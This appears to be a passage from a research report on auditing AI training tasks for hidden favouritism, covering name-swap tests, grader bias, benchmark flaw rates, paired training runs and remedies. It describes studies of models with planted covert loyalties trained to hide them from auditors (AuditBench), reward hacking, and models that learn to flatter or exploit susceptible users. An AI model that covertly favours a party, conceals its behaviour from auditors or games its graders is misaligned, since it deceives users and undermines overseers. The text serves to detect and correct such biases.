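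Secrecy is a harder obstacle, since a developer may refuse to let an outsider sample freely from its whole suite. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) considers an arrangement in which the company discloses only a subset of its data to the auditor, and a supervisory authority with access to the full data checks that the subset is representative. A regulator could do the same for training tasks, but it would do better to draw the sample itself, because a developer could carefully choose a subset that passes the check.

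Once the auditor has drawn a sample properly, neither side should ask for another just because it dislikes the result. The International Plant Protection Convention's standard forbids resampling except for technical reasons, such as a mistake in the sampling. A developer that could demand a fresh sample of 564 after every hit could keep asking until one came back clean, since each has about a 5 per cent chance of missing all 25 biased tasks. If the auditor finds a biased task, the next step is to read every other task by the same writer, with the same grader or about the same party, because the sample was only large enough to find one.

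## How can a reviewer recognise a task that favours one party?

Even when a sample includes the right tasks, the reviewer still has to tell a biased task from a sound one. In an invented example, a simulated employee who looks after a primary school's buildings has quotes for a new roof from two contractors, Alder and Birch. She asks the model for a neutral one-page comparison for the school's governors, who will choose the contractor. Alder would charge £48,000 and take six weeks, while Birch would charge £45,000 and take eight. Each firm has supplied two good references.

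A language model uses a written rubric to score the page out of ten. Accurate prices and dates earn four points, clear writing earns three, and the last three go to "a confident recommendation that reflects Alder's reliability". Nothing in the folder shows that Alder is more reliable than Birch.

A reviewer in a hurry could easily approve this task. The request is ordinary, most of the points reward good work, and the few points for decisiveness look like a sensible way to discourage vague answers. A fixed procedure makes such a task harder to miss. The reviewer records who gains from the top-scoring outcome, asks whether the user or operator would want it, swaps the parties' names, then regrades old attempts and runs new ones, and adds up the results across the suite.

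### Who gains, and did anyone ask for it?

The reviewer first works out from the grader what a full-mark attempt looks like, then records who benefits from it. Here, a page can't earn ten points without recommending Alder, so the entry reads "Alder gains, Birch loses". The reviewer should make an entry even when the winner deserves to win, as supplier A did in the chair dispute, because a reviewer can detect a lean across many sound tasks only if someone has recorded them.

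The highest-scoring attempts are also worth reading, since a grader may reward something its author never intended. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments every one to three days. For the three best attempts in each environment, they rebuilt the finished work from the record of edits and checked what it did. They also looked for large clusters of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that giving the same answer every time earned that score. In a batch of disputes, that answer might be "A is right".

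Next, the reviewer asks whether a declared principal would want the top-scoring outcome. A second person who hasn't seen the rubric can judge this more fairly, preferably with the firms' names blanked out. In the audit behind OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers similarly formed their own view of each task before consulting the automated analysis.

The employee asked for a neutral comparison, and the choice belongs to the governors. The school gave no other instructions, so nobody wanted a recommendation, let alone one fixed in advance. Yet a neutral page can earn at most seven points. If four of sixteen attempts recommend Alder and earn ten while the rest earn seven, the mean is 7.75. Before any scaling, the four have an advantage of +2.25 and the others have −0.75, so training discourages the model from doing what the employee asked.

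### Exchanging the names

A reviewer can measure the suspected favouritism with an identity swap. They take attempts the model has already made, exchange "Alder" and "Birch" in the folder and in the attempts, and grade the attempts again.

| Attempt, as first written | Original score | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the firms neutrally | 7 | 7 |
| Recommends Alder | 10 | 7 |
| Recommends Birch | 7 | 10 |

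For both of the pages that make a recommendation, the score is three points higher when the page recommends Alder than when it recommends Birch. A reviewer can see this by comparing scores page by page, but not from the average, which is 8 both before and after the swap.

The reviewer has to decide in which lines of the rubric to exchange the names. A line such as "states that Alder quotes £48,000" must change along with the folder, or an accurate page would lose marks. The line about Alder's reliability must stay as it is, because it is what the reviewer is testing. Exchanging the names in that line as well would test the grading model's own bias instead, because the two versions of the task would then be identical apart from the names, and a consistent difference in score could come only from how the grading model responds to them.

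A model's scores vary from one reading to the next, so both versions need several gradings. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the formal condition. If *s* is the score and *T* is a change that leaves the facts and logic of an answer *x* intact, an unbiased grader satisfies

E[*s*(*T*(*x*))] = E[*s*(*x*)]

where E stands for the average over repeated gradings.

Model graders often fail tests of this kind. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models give selections of story elements a score out of seven. The average was about 4.9 when the label read "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it attributed the selection to another language model. All ten models favoured selections labelled as their own, and it made almost no difference who had really made them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) measured how often verdicts flip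 when two answers swap labels. In the worst case, swapping "human" and "LLM" flipped 22 per cent of the verdicts given by Google's Gemini.

The results make it plausible that a company's name could affect a score in the same way. They don't measure this, because these labels identify who wrote an answer, and a loyalty concerns whom the answer helps.

Chae and colleagues also give a good reason to regrade the same attempts instead of comparing average scores. In their unlabelled test, the model Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections. Nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections highly, so the gap may not be favouritism. Pages that recommend Alder might likewise score well because they are better.

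The reviewer also can't rely on the grader's written explanation. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reasonably proposes that an irrelevant cue should either have no effect on a grader's verdict or be cited in its explanation as the reason the verdict changed. If the explanation for Alder's ten points mentions only a confident tone, the reviewer can't tell from it whether the name mattered, but can find out by swapping the names and running the grader again.

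Regrading can't show how a conversation would have gone with the names swapped, though. Suppose the hidden instructions for the simulated employee say that she worked with Alder at her last school and warms to anyone who praises Alder. The reviewer has to swap the names in those instructions too and have the model attempt the task again, without training on the results.

If twelve of the sixteen original attempts recommended Alder and about twelve of the new ones recommend Birch, the model is following the employee's hints, whichever firm they favour. If twelve still recommend Alder, the model favours Alder regardless of the hints. It may have learned to do so from this suite, so the reviewer should repeat the test with a copy saved before training.

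Epoch AI had to make the same distinction in January 2026, when it corrected two problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch could regrade the answers models had already given. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch had to run the models again.

### Adding up the suite

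One bad rubric is weak evidence of a wider problem. Its writer may have adapted a real case in which Alder had the better record and forgotten to put that record in the folder. The reviewer therefore tracks, for each party, the number of tasks in which it gains, the number of those in which no declared principal wanted it to gain, the average gap after a swap, and the tasks' training weight. Comparing Alder's figures with its competitors' then shows whether Alder stands out, provided there are enough tasks to rule out luck.

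Some biases show up only in these totals. A wins most of the hundred disputes, but each one would pass every earlier check, including the swap.

The totals are reliable only if the individual entries are, and reviewers disagree. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had two language models judge whether 169 suspicious bug fixes were wrong. The models agreed on 79 per cent of them, a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People will probably find it harder to agree on what a school employee "would want" than on whether a bug fix works. An auditor should have two reviewers code some of the tasks independently, and should report how often they agreed.

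### When favouring a party is right

Many tasks in which a company gains are legitimate. A furniture shop that puts an assistant on its website wants it to sell the shop's sofas, and a task that rewards those sales teaches the model to serve its operator. The roofing rubric could also be legitimate. If the school used only contractors on an approved list, and Alder was the only roofer on it, a good assistant would tell the governors so. The reviewer needs the system message and any policy documents to rule out such a restriction.

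Most of these cases differ from covert favouritism because they are disclosed. The party that gains should be a declared principal, or one that a declared principal has openly asked the model to favour, and the people affected should be able to find this out. Customers on the furniture shop's own website know whose assistant they are talking to, whereas nobody at the school knows that the model has a reason to prefer Alder.

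As with Grok 4, a reviewer can use a swap to tell whether a task rewards deference to a role or a preference for one company. If the reviewer makes a rival shop the operator and the task still rewards attempts that send customers to the first shop, it favours that shop, and the rival has good reason to object.

The user's interests set a limit even on open loyalty. A shop's AI assistant may show the shop's own cots first, but it shouldn't hide a safety recall from a parent who asks whether a cot is safe. A task that rewards hiding the recall is bad, even if the shop asked for it in writing. The reviewer should record it separately from covert favouritism, though, because everyone can see who benefits.

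A harder case is a price-comparison site that calls itself independent while its system message tells the model to put a paying partner first. The customer doesn't know about this arrangement. A model that complies is obeying the operator, a declared principal, so the operator is mainly responsible for the deception. A reviewer should still flag the task, because a model trained on many like it could learn that hiding a beneficiary from the user is a normal part of its job.

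Tasks that favour the developer's own products need particular care, because a reviewer may be inclined to approve them simply because the developer is a declared principal. But if the user asked for the best product on the market, and the developer's published model spec doesn't mention a preference for its own products, neither the spec nor the user's interests justify the score.

### Where a swap fails

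Swapping the parties' names works as a test only if the parties are interchangeable. Suppose the school's old roof contains asbestos and only Alder has a licence to remove it. If both firms are invented, the reviewer can exchange their names throughout the folder, so that Birch has the licence and becomes the right answer. If the companies are real, the model may have learned in training which one has the licence. The swapped folder would then contradict what it learned, and that alone might lower its score.

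Some parties have no counterpart in the task to swap with. For example, a task would make no sense if a country's tax authority and a furniture dealer traded places. The reviewer could instead write the same task about another country's tax authority, or replace both parties with invented ones, and see whether the score changes. Even a sensible swap can leave the model with contradictory files if the reviewer misses names in email addresses, logos or bank records.

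A rubric can also favour a party without naming it. The last three points might go to "a firm with at least forty years in business", and only Alder is that old. If the reviewer swaps the names, Birch becomes the older firm, so a page that recommends Birch earns full marks and the grader looks fair. To catch this, the reviewer has to swap the attribute instead of the names, then ask whether the attribute matters to the user. A long history may be a good reason to trust a roofer, but the criterion is suspicious if rubrics across the suite include it only when it helps Alder.

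Some tasks don't mention a second party, so the reviewer has no names to swap. For example, a coding task might accept only programs that use one company's cloud service. The reviewer can write an equivalent program that uses a competitor's service and see whether it passes. This takes more work than swapping names, and the reviewer first has to notice that another service could do the job.

### How well does review work in practice?

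Tests that accept only one particular solution are common, and expert reviewers often miss them. SWE-bench is a widely used set of bugs from open-source software projects. In 2024 OpenAI had experts check 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three experts on each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500, which an OpenAI model had often failed to solve. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests checked for details of the solution that the problem didn't require.

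One test, for example, loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. A correct solution that gave the function any other name would fail. Someone who read only the description could not have spotted the mismatch.

The 138 were hard problems, so the defect rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 had no defects, about 16 per cent of the set would be defective, even though it had passed three independent reviews.

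OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken. Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they couldn't find any broken tasks that the filter had missed among the other 445.

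Flawed tasks can remain even after a benchmark is repaired. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found that 23 still accepted a wrong solution.

FrontierMath had the same trouble, although mathematics problems with a single right answer ought to be easier to check. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one in twenty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath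 Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

If the error rate was the same at the time of the second reviews in 2024, those reviews caught only about one error in eight. This estimate is crude because Epoch added problems in the meantime and the later review may have counted smaller faults. Even so, it is far below the 30 per cent recognition rate used earlier to illustrate sample sizes. With the lower rate, that example would require about 5,000 readings instead of 1,996.

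None of these reviewers was looking for favouritism, and nobody had tried to hide the flaws from them. Deliberate bias could be harder to find. However, a reviewer doesn't need expertise in a task's subject to see that its rubric mentions Alder by name.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model kept failing them, which is a good way to find graders that reject correct work. A model that has learned to recommend Alder passes the roofing task, so an audit for favouritism must also examine successes. Rajan did this for a public set of training examples, all of which had passed their tests. Of 873 bug fixes that differed from the reference solution, a model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong.

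### Can AI do the reviewing?

Automated review finds faults across more tasks than people could check. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7 per cent of them, and in 38.4 per cent of the professional tasks, which are probably the closest to office work.

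The researchers checked 56 of the major faults by hand and fully confirmed 73 per cent, or 91 per cent counting partial matches. To see what the agent missed, they compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of another benchmark had fixed independently. The agent had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. It generally found more major faults when it could read records of earlier attempts as well as the task, which is another reason for auditors to ask for these records.

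Those error rates may not apply to favouritism. The agent looked for unclear instructions, broken environments and faulty grading. Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks with inherently subjective grading, so a rubric for comparing roofers would have been excluded.

Rajan's results suggest using a model to find suspicious tasks and then running a test to confirm the suspicion. A model predicted whether newly written tests would block known wrong solutions. Of its predictions that they would, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. One Claude model found wrong solutions that passed the tests in 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks, while a newer one averaged 57.8 per cent on the same tasks. An auditor who reports a clean review should therefore name the model used.

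An identity swap is a test of this kind. A model can flag the roofing rubric as suspicious. A reviewer can then compare the scores before and after the swap to check whether Alder's name adds three points, without relying on the model's judgement.

### Could innocent-looking tasks still pass on a preference?

Everything so far assumes that a reviewer can see favouritism, either in a task or in the totals. Two lines of research challenge that. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon describes work on subliminal learning in which a model with a preference for owls passed it on to another model through sequences of numbers alone. This required both models to come from the same base model. In Phantom Transfer, the 2026 experiment by Draganov and colleagues mentioned earlier, a fondness for the United Kingdom survived filtering. The transfer worked even between different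 families of models and after a separate model had rewritten all the training answers, and the researchers couldn't identify what carried the preference.

A reviewer who read those answers would have approved them all. Lamerton and Roger's monitor at least had political violence to recognise.

However, both results come from imitating another model's output, where subtle patterns in the wording can pass on the preference. A model that learns from its own attempts has no such text to copy. In Zarov and colleagues' method, the update also leaves out messages from simulated users and tools, so the outside influence on it is mainly the score, and an innocent-looking scenario can't pass on its author's habits in quite the same way.

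A score carries much less information. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, so the 488,144 rollouts calculated earlier for Zarov and colleagues' training would carry at most about 61 kilobytes in total. That is still more than enough to convey a simple preference. If a model grader gives slightly higher marks to answers in a style that happens to go with liking a certain country, training will strengthen that style, and perhaps the liking too. Parikh's results on brand preferences give some support to this idea, but they can't show that scores alone would be enough, because the training pairs contained text to imitate as well as a judge's choices.

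The objection seems weaker for scored tasks than for imitation, but it still applies in full when a developer uses environments to collect another model's best attempts for imitation. A reviewer therefore has to find out whose attempts the model learned from. If a grader's preference works through style, the favoured party never appears in the task, so the reviewer has no names to swap. The reviewer can instead have an unrelated model grade the same attempts and look for systematic differences. Even a clear difference would show only that the graders' preferences differ, not which party either grader favours.

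## Can test training runs find the bias, and can the tasks be corrected?

An auditor can find out what a batch of tasks teaches, without reading it, by training two copies of the same model. One copy trains on the original batch, and the other trains on the same batch with two parties' names swapped throughout. Both copies then attempt the same new tasks, in which the two parties' interests conflict. If the copies favour different parties, the names in the training tasks are the likely reason, even if nobody spotted anything suspicious in those tasks.

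### An example with two suppliers

Suppose the batch consists of complaints against suppliers A and B. After training, each copy decides 400 new disputes that A should lose, and the same 400 disputes with B in A's place. The evidence is hard to find, so even an impartial model would get many of them wrong.

| Copy | Sides with A | Sides with B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original names | 58% | 47% | +11 points |
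| Trained on the swapped names | 49% | 56% | −7 points |

Let *t* be the effect of the names in the training tasks, and *s* a standing preference for A that both copies share. Then

first copy: *s* + *t* = 11

second copy: *s* − *t* = −7

Half the difference between the gaps gives *t* = 9, and half their sum gives *s* = 2, so about 9 points come from the training names and 2 from a standing preference. This assumes that training on the batch could produce a lean towards B as easily as one towards A, which may be false if A is well known and B is obscure.

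The auditor has to swap the names in the graders too. If a rubric kept rewarding praise of A, both copies would learn to favour A, and the result would look like a preference the model already had. A judge model biased toward A's name would cause the same problem, and the auditor can't swap the names inside its weights. The auditor should therefore test the untrained version of the model on the same disputes. If that version already favoured A by 2 points, the batch probably didn't cause the preference. If it favoured neither supplier, the auditor should examine the grader more closely.

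The earlier model also helps reveal an effect of training that the swap would hide. The two copies side with the supplier in an average of 52.5 per cent of the disputes. If the model did so in only 40 per cent before training, then training on the batch has made it favour suppliers in general.

### How much of the gap is noise?

Each percentage is based on 400 answers, so both estimates have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 9-point estimate is therefore unlikely to be due to which disputes happened to be in the test, but the 2-point estimate easily could be. PrincipalBench, Li and Shi's set of 75 situations, is a good example to follow when writing conflict tasks, but it is too small for this purpose because 75 answers per percentage would give a standard error of 5.8 points.

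Training also adds noise, because two runs on identical tasks can end differently. Suppose the auditor repeats the whole comparison with new random seeds, and the estimates of *t* have a standard deviation of 6 points across pairs of runs. If the estimates average 9 points, the auditor would need five pairs, or ten training runs, for the result to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Published experiments rarely use more than a few training runs per condition. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of how reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour, averages results over four or five reinforcement-learning runs for each condition. Its error bars pool the answers from all the runs, so they don't show how much another run might differ.

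### A trial with answer positions

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment similar to the paired test, but with the position of an answer in place of a company. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten small models on two versions of the set, usually with three seeds. The right answer always came first in one version, and its position varied in the other. Every rewarded answer was correct, so this is the language-model version of the coin experiment that seemed to be missing.

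Many of the models learned to pick the first option. After the biased training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model chose it 94 per cent of the time on new questions with shuffled answers, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent. The larger Qwen models mostly did not develop this habit. Comparing the two versions revealed the habit, but checking questions individually would have found no fault with the training set, as Mishra and colleagues point out.

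Some models still did the mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model worked out the right number and then picked the wrong option in 29 per cent of the test questions. An auditor who runs the paired test should therefore compare the model's reasoning with its decision. A model that finds the delivery note, reads it correctly and still rules for A behaves very differently from one that never opens the folder.

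The learned bias also affected answers to questions unrelated to mathematics. The same Qwen model had to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when that option came first, and never when it came second. This was a single question, and most of the larger models hardly changed their answers to it.

This confound was far stronger than most because the right answer always came first. A supplier that wins 60 per cent of its disputes would give a much weaker signal. A supplier may also have a reputation that the model already knows, which an answer position does not.

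### Cost and smaller models

Testing even one batch can take a lot of compute. In the earlier example, the whole training run contained 20,000 groups of sixteen attempts, or 320,000 rollouts. The claims desk supplied 1,000 of those groups, or 16,000 rollouts, so ten runs on the claims desk alone would take 160,000 rollouts, half as many as the original run. An auditor could do this for a few suspicious batches but not for all of them.

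Testing on a smaller model is cheaper, but it can overstate or understate how a larger model would behave. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings adapted from experiments by Williams and colleagues. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, meaning they rewarded harmful or flattering answers. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when giving advice as a general chatbot (+0.81) and in political conversations (+0.72).

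Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the advice setting step by step. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The correlation came close to the one in the therapy setting only once the susceptible users no longer had a recognisable writing style. Larger models seem to be better at responding to explicit cues to be careful, but also at picking up subtle cues that flattery will be rewarded.

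A loyalty test could go wrong for similar reasons. A small model might not recognise that a subsidiary belongs to A, so the test would miss a bias that the full-sized model learns. The test might also exaggerate a bias, because the small model finds the decisive document less often and so gains more by leaning towards A.

Short test runs can also miss the bias. Three of the Qwen models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained as therapists started with no sign of exploitation. The four-billion-parameter model showed none for the first half of its training, then became more exploitative than the two smallest models. Earlier safety training also affects the result, since two seven-billion-parameter models without it behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. The best stand-in is therefore a copy of the real model saved just before it trained on the batch. If the auditor can't get that copy,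 testing several models of different sizes is better than testing a single model.

### Batches that matter only together

A batch that teaches nothing by itself may still have an effect when combined with others. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small game agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them again to reach another. Agents often still valued what they had learned to value in the first stage, even when the new goal had nothing in common with the old one. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. In that case, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preference.

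These agents are very different from language models, but the finding suggests that testing batches only in isolation is risky. Disputes that teach a model to trust suppliers might have little effect on how it treats A until another batch makes A the most familiar supplier. The auditor can't test every combination, since 50 batches already make 1,225 pairs.

One alternative is to swap the names across the whole suite and, if a gap appears, repeat the test on half the suite, then on a quarter, until a single batch remains. At ten runs per step, this would take about twenty times as much training as the original run, so it is realistic only with a small model. It would also miss two batches whose biases cancel out, and it could fail to find the source if the effect depends on two batches that end up in different halves.

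### Reading a result of zero

If neither copy favours anyone, the batch may be harmless, or the test disputes may have been too unlike the training tasks. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, models trained on exploitable tasks became frequent reward hackers without becoming more broadly misaligned, and the habit seemed to carry over only to similar tasks. But OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved its models' behaviour broadly. It is therefore hard to predict how far a preference for A would carry over to other tasks, so the auditor should include some test cases that closely resemble the training tasks and some that don't, such as purchases or news summaries.

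### Testing the finished model alone

An auditor who has only the finished model can still swap the names in the test disputes. In the example, they would find the 11-point gap but not that 9 of those points came from this batch. This test takes much less compute because it needs no training, and it measures the combined effect of all the batches. It also tests the model that customers will use.

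Lamerton and Roger could detect the loyalty by swapping in other politicians when the auditor knew both the true principal and the activating condition. Questions about the true principal revealed the loyalty in 18 per cent of replies, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for questions about four other politicians. In automated conversations where the auditor knew the principal but not the condition, the true principal didn't stand out.

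*AuditBench* shows more broadly what auditors can find without training records. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all built from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model sixteen times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

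| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words were already fixed | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus records of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
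| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools all used a second model to write large numbers of varied prompts. The same techniques barely helped when the investigator had to write each prompt itself. Tools that looked inside the model being investigated sometimes helped, but never as much as the best of the other tools.

How a model had learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents and then been trained to imitate answers that did not reveal it. The success rate fell to 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and whose later training also marked confessions as bad answers. In that group, no tool improved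 on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

None of the models were trained on scored tasks. A model trained that way practises a behaviour without reading a description of it, so the results for models trained on example conversations are probably the better guide. The figures may still be optimistic. The researchers planted each behaviour with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a habit picked up across a large suite of tasks. They also used some of the models with the Russian preference to develop the tools.

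Ordinary conversation rarely revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic, but an audit could find it. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, many of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. In the two groups with the milder concealment training, it identified the favouritism in 15 and 14 of 16 attempts. The group that learned from conversations had trained only on the assistant's side of them, so having the model write users' messages might also work after training on scored tasks, where the update can leave out the user's words too.

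That hint about Anthropic gave the investigator a suspect, and evidence from the environments can supply one from the start. If the win counts point to A, the search through 25 principals and 40 conditions shrinks from 20,000 conversations to 800. If they also point to refund disputes, the auditor needs only 20. *AuditBench* supports putting effort into narrowing the search, since its investigator often had relevant evidence and still failed to guess the behaviour. The auditor could use the saving to run many more conversations about the one suspicion.

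### Correcting the tasks

Once an auditor has found a bias, the developer can change the tasks in several ways, and each repairs a different fault.

If the developer assigns the parties' names at random each time a task comes up, a name can't predict the verdict. This would correct the hundred disputes without changing their evidence. A judge model that gives A higher marks would still be biased, so the developer should also hide the names from the grader wherever the grader doesn't need them.

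Assigning company names at random makes some tasks less realistic, because real companies have different products, licences and records. Using invented companies avoids contradictions but gives the model less practice with real ones. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the loss in general skill may be small. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model in one of four settings at a time and tested it in the others. Training on a simple box-pushing puzzle preserved skills in other settings better than training on a simulation of household chores, so realism didn't explain the differences.

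Liu and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the training tasks. This raised success in unfamiliar settings by 6 to 33 per cent in relative terms for the version of the model first trained on demonstrations. Varying the details of a dispute might likewise improve a model's skill, as well as obscure who usually wins. But the study measured skill rather than favouritism, and four settings are too few to establish what makes a task realistic enough.

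Randomly varying the training tasks does not always correct a wrong goal. In the grid-world experiments of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned the wrong goal. Methods that searched for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible one, did better, though not in every case. A developer could similarly look for disputes in which siding with A loses the model the most reward, and train on those more often.

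This amounts to adding conflict tasks. A wins ninety of the hundred disputes, so the developer would have to write eighty more that A loses to bring its share of wins down to half. Repeating the ten existing losses nine times as often would also balance the numbers, but the model might memorise those ten. The coin experiments showed that counterexamples can work even when they are rare, but the developer shouldn't rely on that.

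If A actually wins nine disputes in ten, an even split teaches the model the wrong idea of how often A wins. That seems acceptable for a clerk's assistant, which should decide from the documents, but it would be a bigger problem for a model that has to estimate how a complaint will end. The new tasks should also be mixed with disputes that A deserves to win, or the model may learn to rule against A whatever the documents show.

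Corrections can also make a loyalty harder to find by narrowing it. Lamerton and Roger's examples of refusing to help other politicians narrowed the loyalty in this way. If every new conflict task is a refund dispute, the model may learn to be fair about refunds but keep favouring A in purchasing. The developer therefore needs conflict tasks across many kinds of work, and the auditor should hold some back for testing.

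Balancing the sources addresses faults with a common origin, such as a supplier's template. The developer can limit how many of A's tasks come from any one supplier, or have a second model grade a share of them. The tasks lose little realism and may gain some, since different writers know different parts of a trade. But the developer loses expertise if only one supplier understands the work, and balancing achieves little if all the suppliers use the same language model to write their tasks.

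The developer can also remove the biased tasks. This is the right fix when a rubric rewards praise of Alder, but removing every dispute that involves A would also remove the model's chance to learn to treat A fairly. In the earlier example, dropping the claims desk would remove about a tenth of the effective training, and the model would have to learn that work elsewhere.

### The model that has already trained

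None of these changes affects a model that has finished training. The surest remedy is to go back to a copy saved before the biased tasks and retrain it on corrected ones. *AuditBench* describes a similar repair, made after some of its models began inventing replies from the user. The researchers traced the fault to training examples that had a user's message where the model's answer should have been, then corrected the data and retrained the affected models. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent. They could do this because they still had the data. For a large developer, going back to an earlier copy could mean discarding weeks of training.

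Continuing to train the existing model on corrected tasks is cheaper, but it may repair only the behaviour those tasks cover. Mishra and colleagues gave their biased models another 200 steps of training with shuffled answers. Some returned almost to normal on mathematics. But on 50 questions about other subjects, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose the first option about 84 per cent of the time in two of its three runs, compared with 24 to 32 per cent for versions that never had the biased training. When the first option was killing people for money, the model still chose it in 70 per cent of attempts.

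Teaching the model the right belief isn't a dependable shortcut either. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether training on specially written documents could stop reward hacking from making a model misbehave more widely. The model's behaviour suggested it had absorbed the intended belief, but reward hacking still increased its misalignment. By the same reasoning, a model trained on many documents about its impartiality might claim to be impartial about A and still favour it.

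A corrected suite is therefore evidence about the next model. To clear the current one, the auditor has to retest it with conflict tasks that weren't used in the correction, including kinds of work that the corrected tasks don't cover. If the model still favours A on those tasks once the suite is fair, the developer should go back to the earlier copy.
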